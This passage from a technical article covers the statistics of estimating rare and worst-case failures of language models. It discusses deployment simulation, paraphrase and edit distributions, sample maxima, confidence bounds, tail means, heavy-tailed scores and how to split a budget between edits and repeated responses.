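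Real inputs are also less likely to look like a test. When asked to tell real conversations from evaluations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% for conventional benchmarks.

The main weakness for tail risk is that a limited sample can miss rare behaviors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behavior just below that rate would still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

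The sample also doesn't quite match the real distribution, because it leaves out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Outsiders can't get these logs, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still surprisingly good for such old data.

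Deployment simulation covers all kinds of requests, whereas an edit distribution covers the wordings of one request. Few logs contain enough versions of a single request to sample from, but logs can still show how common each family of edits is. If a model fails on 0.01% of typos, 0.1% of paraphrases and 1% of translations, equal weights give an overall failure rate of 0.37%. If users' inputs are 90% typos, 9% paraphrases and 1% translations, the rate is 0.028%. An evaluator who doesn't know the right weights can publish the rate for each family so that others can apply their own weights.

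### Duplicates, near-copies and missing edits

A model asked for 100 paraphrases might return one text 60 times and 40 other texts once each. If only the repeated text causes a failure, the failure rate is 60% under the generator's own distribution, but one in 41, or 2.4%, if each distinct text counts once. Which figure is right depends on the distribution the evaluator chose beforehand. If the generator defines the distribution, the duplicates have to stay in the sample because they show how likely the text is. When the model being tested runs at temperature 0, the evaluator can usually reuse its first response to a repeated text instead of querying it again. Deleting the duplicates doesn't produce a uniform sample, because the texts the generator produces most often are still the most likely to be included.

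Some edits have no effect, for example removing the comments from a program that has none. Ackerman and colleagues try each random edit up to 30 times to get a change. Retrying is sensible, but it alters the distribution, so the evaluator should decide in advance whether unchanged inputs count.

Near-copies are harder to notice than exact copies. A hundred paraphrases that differ only in punctuation will probably all pass or all fail. The estimate is still unbiased if they are independent draws from the chosen distribution. But if the evaluator made them by adjusting one paraphrase a hundred times, treating them as 100 independent draws greatly overstates the evidence.

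The most serious problem is an edit that the generator never produces, because no number of samples will reveal it. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases written by GPT-4o did little harm. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average, compared with 6.5 points for the worst word-level edit. The model may handle paraphrases well, but Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may also have standardized the language and made the questions easier. If so, an evaluator who relied on such paraphrases would miss the awkward wordings that lower accuracy.

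The share of draws that are texts appearing only once in the sample estimates the chance that the next draw will be new (the Good–Turing estimate). In the example above, 40 of the 100 draws were such texts, so that chance is roughly 40%, and the generator can produce many more texts than the sample contains. But the estimate covers only texts that the generator can produce. If a share $m$ of real wordings lies outside its range and the failure rate within its range is $p$, the overall rate could be anything from $(1-m)p$ to $(1-m)p + m$. With $p$ at one in 10,000 and $m$ at 1%, the upper end is just over 1%, about a hundred times the measured rate. Using several generators and adding real user inputs can reduce $m$, though past conversations can't include requests that people will make only after a new model has new abilities.

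## Plain sampling and its error at a given budget

Plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling, means drawing $n$ edits independently from the edit distribution, scoring each one and weighting the scores equally. We assume for now that one response is enough to determine an edit's score exactly, so a budget of 1,000 responses gives 1,000 scored edits. (When responses to the same edit vary, some of the budget may be needed to sample the same edit more than once.) Let $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge s_{(n)}$ be the scores sorted from worst to best. Every tail quantity can be estimated from this sorted list, but some estimates are far more accurate than others.

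### The maximum

The obvious estimate of the maximum is $s_{(1)}$, the worst score in the sample. It can't exceed the true maximum, so it tends to be too low. On the 20 edits used earlier, the true maximum is 0.9, but the worst of ten draws averages 0.53.

The size of the shortfall depends on how rare the worst edits are, which the evaluator doesn't know. What the evaluator can work out is how far into the tail the sample is likely to reach. One draw misses the worst share $\alpha$ of edits with probability $1-\alpha$, so $n$ draws include at least one of them with probability

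$$1-(1-\alpha)^n.$$

To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the worst 5% of edits, the evaluator needs 59 draws. The worst 1% requires 299 draws and the worst 0.1% requires 2,995. These numbers hold for any model and any judge. After 299 draws, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the worst score in the sample is at least as high as the 99th percentile of scores across all edits. Edits beyond that percentile could still be much worse.

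Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, found this problem in an older generation of models. They took everyday requests from a public benchmark, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, corrected the paraphrases by hand, and scored seven models on all eleven wordings. The score was a win rate, the judge's estimate of the probability that the model's answer beats GPT-4's, so lower is worse. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, averaged 29.18% over all wordings and 9.38% on the worst wording of each request. In one case, a smaller Llama model scored 0.99 when asked whether an email with a given subject line was spam and 0.0005 when asked the same thing in different words.

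To decide how many paraphrases they needed, Cao and colleagues computed the worst score in every possible subset of the eleven wordings and averaged over subsets of the same size. They conclude that the scores "converge quickly" and that ten paraphrases are enough, but their data don't support this. The average worst win rate was 29.18 with one wording, 21.01 with two, 15.40 with four and 11.19 with eight, so each doubling lowered it by 27% or 28%. It was 9.93 with ten wordings and 9.38 with eleven. The absolute drops do get smaller, but they have to, because a win rate can't go below zero. If the pattern continued, the worst win rate would be about 8 with 16 wordings and 6 with 32. Measured as severity, which is 100 minus the win rate, the average worst score rose from 70.8 with one wording to 90.6 with eleven and was still rising at that point.

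Cao and colleagues also looked for a way to identify the worst wording without testing them all, and didn't find one. The probability a model assigned to a wording was a poor predictor of how well it would answer. Predictions from one model's internal activity were close to chance. When they showed models a request's best and worst wordings and asked which would get the better answer, the most accurate model was right 59% of the time. Bad wordings didn't carry over between models either. Even the three Llama models shared a worst wording for only 2% of requests. Better predictors may exist now, but an evaluator without one has to sample wordings, and do so again for each new model.

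### The expected worst of k

Averaging over subsets was a good idea, even if the conclusion was wrong. A sample of $n \ge k$ random edits can estimate the average worst score among $k$ random edits without bias, though the true maximum may be out of reach. In practice, this average is the worst score that someone who sends $k$ wordings should expect.

Nobody has to list the subsets to compute it. The edit ranked $i$ is the worst in a subset of size $k$ exactly when the other $k-1$ members come from the $n-i$ edits ranked below it. Counting those subsets gives

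$$\hat W_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, s_{(i)}.$$

If the five scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, and $k = 2$, the worst edit has a weight of 4/10 and the next one 3/10, so the estimate is 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42.

Tang, Lee and colleagues derived this formula in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) to predict the best result a researcher would get from $k$ attempts at tuning a neural network. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) derives it by the same kind of counting. Tang and colleagues were correcting an earlier method that drew the $k$ values from the sample with replacement. That method can pick the same edit twice, which wastes a draw and lowers the estimate. On the five scores above, it gives 0.38. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations with 25 samples, the bias was large enough to make the worse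 of two networks look better.

The formula gives no estimate for $k > n$. As $k$ approaches $n$, it puts nearly all its weight on the few worst scores, and at $k = n$ it is just the sample maximum. The bootstrap, a common way to get error bars, resamples the data many times and measures how much the estimate varies, but no resample can contain a score worse than the worst one observed. Tang and colleagues found that, with 50 samples, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals around the older estimate contained the true value only about 70% of the time by $k = 20$.

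### Exceedance probabilities

To estimate an exceedance probability $p$, the evaluator reports the share $\hat p$ of sampled edits that score at or above the threshold. This estimate is unbiased. Each draw counts as 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ draws has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error,

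$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

When failures are rare, the relative error is close to $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends mostly on how many failures are found and very little on how many edits pass. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%, and four give about 50%.

Solving for $n$ gives the number of draws needed for a relative error of $r$, which is $(1-p)/(p r^2)$, or roughly $1/(p r^2)$. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, a 10% error takes a million draws and a 50% error takes 40,000. At that rate, 500 draws would contain no failures 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues did estimate harm probabilities of this size from 500 responses, but by sampling from a model that fails more often.

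A sample without failures makes the formula useless, because plugging in $\hat p = 0$ gives a standard error of 0. The evaluator can still set an upper bound. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ draws contain no failures is $(1-p)^n$. This equals 5% when $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. So the 95% upper bound is

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

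If 1,000 draws produce no failures, the evaluator can rule out failure rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 draws without a failure.

When $x > 0$ of the $n$ draws fail, the upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the failure rate at which $x$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which $x$ or more would. Software computes both from the beta distribution. For 2 failures in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 0.2% and the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.72%. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from −0.08% to 0.48%, so it includes impossible negative rates and its upper end is too low.

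The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever $n$ and $p$ are, but it is somewhat wider than necessary. After zero failures its upper end is about $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$, because the 5% chance of error is split equally between the two sides. An evaluator who only wants an upper bound can allow the whole 5% on that side.

### Quantiles

The sample quantile is also easy to read from the sorted list. With 1,000 draws and $\alpha = 5\%$, it is roughly the 50th-worst score. Its large-sample variance is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n f(q)^2)$, where $f(q)$ is the probability density of the scores at the quantile $q$. This density is hard to estimate in the tail because few scores fall there.

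Counting samples gives a confidence interval for the true quantile without requiring the density. The number of sampled edits that score worse than the true quantile averages 50, with a standard deviation of 6.9, so it lies between 37 and 63 about 95% of the time. The true quantile therefore lies between the 64th-worst and 37th-worst scores with about 95% confidence. If those two scores are close together, the quantile is well estimated.

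Unlike the sample maximum, a sample quantile can be too high or too low on average. Kim and Hardy (2007), in *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, simulated three kinds of insurance loss and estimated the 99% quantile from 200 draws. Either the second-worst or the third-worst loss can legitimately serve as the sample quantile. The third-worst was too low by 6% to 8% on average, and the second-worst was too high by 3.5% to 12%.

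### The tail mean

To estimate the tail mean, the evaluator averages the worst $\alpha n$ scores. If $\alpha n$ isn't a whole number, let $m$ be its whole part and include the next score with a fractional weight:

$$\hat C = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_{(i)} + (\alpha n - m)\, s_{(m+1)}\Big).$$

This estimate understates severity on average. A formula that Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, take from earlier work in finance makes the reason clear. The true tail mean $C$ is also the solution to a minimization problem,

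$$C = \min_t \Big\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(S-t)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(S-t)_+$ is the amount by which a score exceeds $t$, or zero if it doesn't. The minimum occurs at the true quantile, $t = q$. Replacing the expectation with a sample average and minimizing gives exactly $\hat C$. If the evaluator knew $q$ and used it for $t$, the result would be right on average. But $\hat C$ uses whichever $t$ gives the lowest value for the sample at hand, so it can never be higher than that unbiased result and is often lower.

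*A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* proves that no unbiased estimator of the tail mean exists without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. CTE stands for conditional tail expectation, the actuaries' name for the tail mean. The bias is usually small next to the random error. For the worst 5% of losses, Kim and Hardy found a bias of 1.3% to 2.7% of the true value at 200 draws, with a standard error of 13% to 18%. At 1,000 draws the bias was 0.3% to 0.5% and the standard error 6% to 8%. Estimating the bias with the bootstrap and adding it back removed nearly all of it, but this made the estimates more variable, and the total error was very slightly larger. For the worst 1% at 200 draws, where the estimate uses only two losses, the bias was 4% to 6%.

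### How large the tail mean's error is

The same minimization problem leads to the standard error. The expression in braces is flat near its minimum, so a small mistake in the estimated quantile hardly affects the result. In a large sample the evaluator can therefore treat $q$ as known and write

$$\hat C \approx q + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (S_i - q)_+.$$

This is an ordinary average, and its variance is $\mathrm{Var}\big((S-q)_+\big)/(\alpha^2 n)$. Let $V$ be the variance of the scores within the tail. For the share $\alpha$ of edits in the tail, $S-q$ has a mean of $C-q$ and a mean square of $V + (C-q)^2$. For the rest, $(S-q)_+$ is zero. Hence

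$$\mathrm{Var}\big((S-q)_+\big) = \alpha\big(V + (C-q)^2\big) - \alpha^2 (C-q)^2,$$

and dividing by $\alpha^2 n$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat C) \approx \frac{V + (1-\alpha)(C-q)^2}{\alpha n}.$$

Manistre and Hancock published this formula for insurers in *Variance of the CTE Estimator* (2005). *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) proves that in large samples the errors follow a normal distribution with this variance. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula reduces to the usual $V/n$ for a mean.

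Suppose the worst 5% of edits start at a score of 0.4 and average 0.6, with a variance of 0.02 among them. With 1,000 draws, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.2^2}{0.05 \times 1000} = \frac{0.058}{50} = 0.00116,$$

so the standard error is 0.034. Reducing it to 0.01 takes $0.058/(0.05 \times 0.01^2) = 11{,}600$ draws. If two models' tail means differ by 0.05, separate samples of 1,000 draws for each can't reliably tell them apart, because the standard error of the difference is 0.048.

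Manistre and Hancock, in their later *Summary of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"* (2008), attribute the second term in the numerator to uncertainty about where the tail begins. A sample of 1,000 should contain 50 edits that score above 0.4, but it may well contain 40 or 60. With 40, the 50 worst scores include ten from milder edits, and with 60, they exclude the ten mildest of those above 0.4. Computing the standard error of the average of the 50 worst scores as if they were an ordinary sample omits this term and gives $\sqrt{0.02/50} = 0.020$, which is 40% too small.

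The truncated mean is $\alpha$ times the tail mean, so its estimate and standard error are also $\alpha$ times those of the tail mean, and its relative error is the same. In the example, the estimate is 0.030 with a standard error of 0.0017.

The next table applies these formulas to three budgets, using the same example for the tail mean.

| Draws | Worst share of edits the sample reaches with 95% probability | Relative error if $p = 1\%$ | Relative error if $p = 0.1\%$ | Standard error of the tail mean at 5% |
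|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 99% | 316% | 0.108 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 31% | 100% | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 9.9% | 32% | 0.011 |

The second column is also the upper bound on the failure rate when the sample contains no failures. A tail mean, like an exceedance probability, takes more draws to estimate as the tail fraction $\alpha$ shrinks. *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (2021) gives the number of draws as roughly $1/\alpha$ times the inverse square of the relative error. If the worst 1% had the same quantile, mean and variance as the worst 5% in the example, a standard error of 0.01 would take almost 60,000 draws.

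### When the tail contains only a few draws

These formulas assume that the tail contains a reasonable number of draws. With 100 draws and $\alpha = 1\%$, the tail contains only one draw ($\alpha n = 1$), so the estimated tail mean is the sample maximum, $s_{(1)}$.

Suppose 0.2% of edits score 1.0 and all the others score 0.1. The worst 1% then contains one catastrophic edit for every four ordinary ones, and its mean is 0.28. With a sample of 100, the estimate of this mean is the single highest score. It is 0.1 if the sample contains no catastrophic edit, which happens 82% of the time, and 1.0 otherwise. The average estimate is 0.26, so the bias is small, but each estimate is either 0.18 too low or 0.72 too high. The evaluator can't detect this with the usual standard error, because a single score has no spread from which to estimate $V$.

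The relevant sample size is therefore $\alpha n$, not $n$. Abhishek and colleagues compute each tail mean from about 45 of their 901 prompts, which is enough for a useful estimate but not to distinguish models whose tail means are close.

### Judges with few possible scores

The ties that such judges produce affect estimation in two ways. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that call a language model several times per run, for which plain sampling takes a lot of computation. It proposes a scheme that takes less by concentrating on the steps that affect the tail most. Its analysis requires the boundary of the tail to fall inside a group of tied scores. In its example, restated with severity in place of returns, 4% of runs score 1, 8% score 0.5 and 88% score 0. The worst 10% includes all of the 4% and three quarters of the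 8%, for a mean of 0.7. Small fluctuations in the sample leave the boundary at 0.5, so the variance formula works and gives a standard error of 0.031 at 1,000 draws.

The formula fails if the boundary falls exactly between two groups, as it did between the scores of 0.2 and 0.5 at $\alpha = 10\%$ for the 20 edits. The estimator fills the gap with scores of 0.2 if a sample contains too few draws of the two worst edits, and discards some of the 0.5s if it contains too many. At 1,000 draws the estimate averages about 0.689 instead of 0.70. Quadrupling the draws halves both this bias and the standard error, so the bias never becomes negligible relative to the standard error. The evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing a slightly different $\alpha$ before collecting data.

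Bourigault and colleagues also show that the tail mean can reduce to a multiple of the overall mean. Suppose most edits get the lowest possible score, 0, and only 2% score higher. The worst 5% then includes every edit with a positive score, so the tail mean is exactly 20 times the overall mean. Two such models rank in the same order on both measures, and the relative error is the same. For a model that rarely fails, a 5% tail mean may therefore add no information beyond the average. A smaller tail fraction would fix that but require more draws.

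### Bounds that hold at any sample size

The standard error is a large-sample approximation. Statisticians have also proved concentration bounds, which limit the probability of a large error at every sample size. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2019), in *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards*, give one for scores between $-b$ and $b$. For a tail fraction $\alpha$,

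$$P\big(|\hat C - C| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 6\exp\left(-\,n\alpha\,\frac{(\varepsilon/b)^2}{10 + 1.6\,\varepsilon/b}\right).$$

The bound applies to scores between 0 and 1 once 0.5 is subtracted from each, which makes $b = 0.5$. With 1,000 draws and $\alpha = 5\%$, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the error is below 0.53. The large-sample formula gave a 95% margin of 0.067 for the example above. To guarantee that margin with this bound, the evaluator would need about 55,000 draws.

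Other bounds are also loose at this budget. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a bound that shrinks when the tail mean is small, which should suit a safe model. In the example, it still allows the true tail mean to be 0.46 higher than the estimate. It also can't be applied directly, because its formula includes the true tail mean, which is unknown.

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (2026), a paper on planning under uncertainty, uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the share of sampled edits above any score can be from the true share. With 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, the true share exceeds the sample share by at most 3.9 percentage points at every score. The upper bound on the tail mean therefore counts an extra 3.9% of edits as having the worst possible score. When the tail is only 5% of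 edits, this bound is at least 0.77, even if every sampled edit scored 0. With 10,000 draws, this minimum falls to 0.24, and the bound starts to be informative.

These bounds hold even for the worst distribution their assumptions allow, and most judges' scores are much better behaved. They still show that the narrow margin from the large-sample formula depends on how well the sample represents the tail.

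### Scores with no upper limit

All the bounds above require a largest possible score. Cost, running time and response length may not have one, and a few enormous values can dominate the tail mean. If the distribution's tail is heavy enough, $V$ is infinite and the formula for the standard error is invalid, even though it still gives a finite value when computed from a sample.

The usual remedy is to clip the scores, which means replacing every score above a limit $b$ with $b$. Clipping prevents one huge value from ruining the estimate, but it makes the estimate too low by $\mathbb{E}[(S-b)_+]/\alpha$ on average, provided $b$ is above the quantile. Suppose the length of a reply, in thousands of text fragments, exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-1.5}$ for all $x \ge 1$. The mean length is 3 and the variance is infinite. The worst 5% of replies start at 7.4 and average 22.1. With 1,000 draws,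 clipping has these effects:

| Clipping limit | Average estimate | Standard error | Total error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.8 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 18.1 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 20.8 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 21.7 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| None | about 22.1 | infinite | infinite |

A limit of about 100 works best here. It omits 18% of the tail mean but makes the estimate usable. The best limit rises with more draws, because the standard error falls while the bias at any given limit stays the same.

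An evaluator who doesn't know the distribution can't calculate the best limit. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, assume a known bound $u$ on the average of $|S|^p$ for some $p$ between 1 and 2. They discard the $i$th draw if its score is above $(ui/\ln(1/\delta))^{1/p}$, where $\delta$ is the error probability the evaluator will accept. That seems a poor choice for safety work, because a discarded reply of a million fragments adds less to the estimate than a kept reply of ten thousand. Kagrecha and colleagues instead count a score above the limit $b$ as $b$. They also avoid assuming a known $u$ by letting $b$ grow with the sample size $n$, as $n$ to some power below one half. Their guarantee applies only once $b$ is large enough, which is certain to happen as $n$ grows.

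Their bound for clipped estimates is

$$P\big(|\hat C_b - C| \ge \Delta\big) \le 6\exp\left(-\,n\alpha\,\frac{\Delta^2}{48\,b^2}\right),$$

and it applies only if $b$ is large enough to keep the clipping bias below $\Delta/2$ for every distribution that satisfies the assumption. For the reply lengths above, this requires a limit of about 150,000. Guaranteeing an error below 5 with 95% confidence would then take more than four trillion draws, although a limit of 100 already gives a typical error of 4.9 with a thousand. The theorem is correct, but it's no guide to choosing a budget.

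Mulumudi and colleagues worked out how much of this difficulty is unavoidable. They assume that the average of $S^{1+\lambda}$ is at most $M$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, with smaller values of $\lambda$ allowing heavier tails. The error then shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\, M^{1/(1+\lambda)}\, n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)},$$

and they prove that no method can improve on this rate without further assumptions. At $\lambda = 1$, where the variance is finite, halving the error takes four times as many draws, as usual. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it takes eight times as many, and at $\lambda = 0.25$ it takes 32 times as many. They clip at $(Mn)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$, which for the reply lengths and 1,000 draws is about 960 if $\lambda = 0.4$. From the table, that is a reasonable limit but not the best one.

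They also consider data in which some scores are wrong, for example because a logging fault recorded a length of a billion. They divide the sample into groups, compute a clipped estimate in each and take the median, so a few corrupted groups can't move the result far. But no estimator can make a comparison reliable if it depends on events the sample hardly contains. When tails are heavy, one observation can reverse which of two options has the lower estimated tail mean, even if the true values are far apart. The probability of such a reversal falls only as a power of $n$, not exponentially. An evaluator who ranks two models by the cost of their longest replies should therefore remove the single longest reply and check whether the ranking changes.

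Most systems stop a reply at some maximum length. If the test uses the same maximum as the product, clipping replies there introduces no bias, because users' replies are cut off at the same point. The scores then have an upper limit, so the standard error is finite, though it may still be large. An evaluator without such a limit can report the probability that a reply exceeds a chosen length. The error of that estimate doesn't depend on how far the longest replies exceed that length.

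## Dividing the budget between edits, questions and repeated responses

The formulas for plain sampling assume that one response gives an edit's exact score. When a model picks its words at random, one response gives only a noisy estimate of how badly the model handles the edit. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) put data science questions to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 100 times each. On some of the harder questions, it succeeded and failed about equally often.

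Let an edit's score now be its average severity over all the responses the model might give. The evaluator draws $m$ edits, collects $r$ responses to each and estimates each edit's score by the average severity of its $r$ responses. This is nested sampling, and it requires $B = mr$ responses in total.

The evaluator doesn't need nested sampling to estimate the chance that a randomly drawn edit produces a harmful response. They can take one response per edit, count each response as one draw and use the earlier formulas unchanged. The same goes for the average severity of the worst 5% of individual responses. Nested sampling is needed for claims about the edits themselves, such as "the worst 5% of wordings produce a harmful response 30% of the time". A developer who wants to fix the model needs such claims to tell whether a few wordings reliably produce harmful responses or every wording carries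 the same small risk.

### Why noise inflates a tail mean

Suppose the model responds harmfully to each of 100 edits exactly 5% of the time. No edit is worse than any other, so the true tail mean at 5% is 5%. If the evaluator tries each edit once, about five will fail. Those five become the worst 5% of the sample, and they look certain to fail. Over many repetitions of the experiment the estimate averages 83%, because some samples contain fewer than five failures. More responses reduce the error, but slowly:

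| Responses per edit | Total responses | Average estimate of the tail mean (true value 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 83% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 22% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 6.4% |

When an evaluator ranks edits by their estimated scores, the top of the ranking includes edits that scored badly by chance as well as edits that are actually bad. The evaluator then overestimates how severe the top-ranked edits are. This is often called the winner's curse.

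Drawing too few edits tends to make the estimate of tail risk too low, because the sample usually misses the worst edits. An evaluator who draws ten edits and two responses to each can overestimate how bad those ten are and still miss the worst edits. The two errors have different causes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

### How many responses per edit

For an ordinary average, repeating an edit is a waste. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the true scores between edits and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of responses to the same edit. The variance of the overall average is

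$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mr} = \frac{r\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{B},$$

which is lowest at $r = 1$. This changes if edits are expensive to prepare. If writing and checking an edit costs as much as $c$ responses, the best choice is $r = \sqrt{c\,\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2}$. With equal variances and paraphrases that each cost as much as nine responses, that is three responses per paraphrase.

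A tail mean needs repeated responses even when edits are free, because of the bias. The size of the bias follows from the minimization formula used earlier, in which the tail mean is the lowest value of $t + \mathbb{E}[(S-t)_+]/\alpha$. Averaging $r$ responses adds an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/r$ to each score. Far from $t$, upward and downward errors cancel. Near $t$ they don't, because $(S-t)_+$ is flat below $t$ and rises above it. The net effect is to raise the expectation by about $f(t)\sigma^2/(2r)$, where $f(t)$ is the density of true scores at $t$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of responses to edits that score about $t$. Setting $t$ to the quantile $q$ gives

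$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{b}{r}, \qquad b = \frac{f(q)\,\sigma^2}{2\alpha}.$$

Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, derived this bias for banks, which face the same problem when they simulate many market scenarios and have to estimate the value of their holdings in each one. (Their final formula omits the factor $1/\alpha$, though the steps leading to it include it.)

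If $v/m$ is the variance of the estimated tail mean, the mean squared error is roughly

$$\frac{v}{m} + \frac{b^2}{r^2} = \frac{vr}{B} + \frac{b^2}{r^2}.$$

Raising $r$ reduces the bias but leaves fewer edits. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise,

$$r^* = \left(\frac{2b^2B}{v}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad m^* = \left(\frac{vB^2}{2b^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The number of responses per edit should therefore grow as $B^{1/3}$ and the number of edits as $B^{2/3}$. The squared error then shrinks as $B^{-2/3}$. With eight times the budget, the evaluator would double the responses per edit and quadruple the edits, which would halve the error. With exact scores, four times the budget would be enough to halve it.

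In the earlier example, the worst 5% of edits started at a score of 0.4 and averaged 0.6, with a variance of 0.02, which makes $v = 1.16$. These figures fit a density that falls linearly from 1/6 at a score of 0.4 to zero at 1. If responses to edits near the boundary have a variance of 0.06, then $b = 0.1$.

| Budget | Best $r$ | Edits | Typical error | Typical error at $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
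| 1,000 | 3 | 333 | 0.068 | 0.106 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 1,666 | 0.031 | 0.101 |
| 100,000 | 12 | 8,333 | 0.014 | 0.100 |

With one response per edit, the bias keeps the error at about 0.1 no matter how many edits the evaluator draws. But the best number of responses per edit is still small. In a bell-shaped example with a budget of 1,024, Gordy and Juneja found that the best number of trials per scenario was below six. With 64 times the budget, that number roughly quadrupled, while the number of scenarios rose about 16-fold.

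Gordy and Juneja prove these rates for exceedance probabilities and quantiles of the edits' scores. For the tail mean, they analyze the bias but not the variance, as *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) points out, so the calculation above uses the variance formula for plain sampling. Their proofs require the true scores to have a smooth density, the noise to have enough finite moments and the budget to be large. The 100 identical edits break the smoothness condition because their true scores are all equal. The bias for these edits shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{r}$, which is why going from 100 responses to 1,000 reduced it from 4.8 points to 1.4, rather than to the 0.5 that a $1/r$ rate would give.

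Noise usually raises the measured share of edits above a high threshold, because more edits lie just below the threshold than just above it. It can bias a quantile estimate up or down, and the evaluator can't tell which without knowing something about the distribution of scores, according to *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement* (2017).

### Removing the bias

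The simplest remedy is to collect fresh responses to the edits that looked worst and estimate their severity from the fresh responses alone. For the 100 identical edits, this estimate averages exactly 5%. If the first round collected 10 responses to each of 1,000 edits, collecting another 100 for each of the worst 50 increases the total number of responses by only half.

Fresh responses give an unbiased estimate for the selected edits, but those edits may not be the worst in the sample. The fresh estimate is therefore too low on average and the original estimate too high, so the tail mean of the sampled edits lies between their averages. Suppose the true scores are normally distributed and the noise in each edit's average has the same variance as the true scores. The original estimate then overstates the distance between the tail mean and the ordinary mean by 41%, and the fresh estimate understates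 it by 29%. A wide gap between the two estimates suggests that the ranking is mostly noise.

An evaluator who can't collect more responses can split the existing ones in half, rank the edits on one half, and score the worst-ranked edits on the other. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data. Each ranking is less accurate, though, because it uses only half the responses.

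In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem at the other end of the distribution, where developers try many prompts and report the best one's score. They split the questions instead of the responses, used one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averaged over ten splits. On math questions with prompts found by random search, the winning prompt's reported score averaged 3.1 points above their reference. But their reference gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist, so most of that gap comes from comparing the best prompt with a typical one. When they compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and their own method by 0.24, so the winner's curse was evidently small in that case. In their simulations the curse grew with the number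 of candidates, and a search for the worst edit may have thousands.

The jackknife can remove most of the bias without extra responses. The evaluator computes the tail estimate from all $r$ responses and again from each half of them. The bias is about $b/r$ with all the responses and $2b/r$ with half, so doubling the full estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-estimates cancels the bias. When Gordy and Juneja estimated an exceedance probability of 1% with 32 trials per scenario, the jackknife reduced the bias from 9% of the true value to 0.3% but raised the standard deviation by about a quarter. The correction is less effective when the bias isn't proportional to $1/r$, as with the 100 identical edits with 100 responses each, where it lowers the average estimate only from 9.8% to 7.6%.

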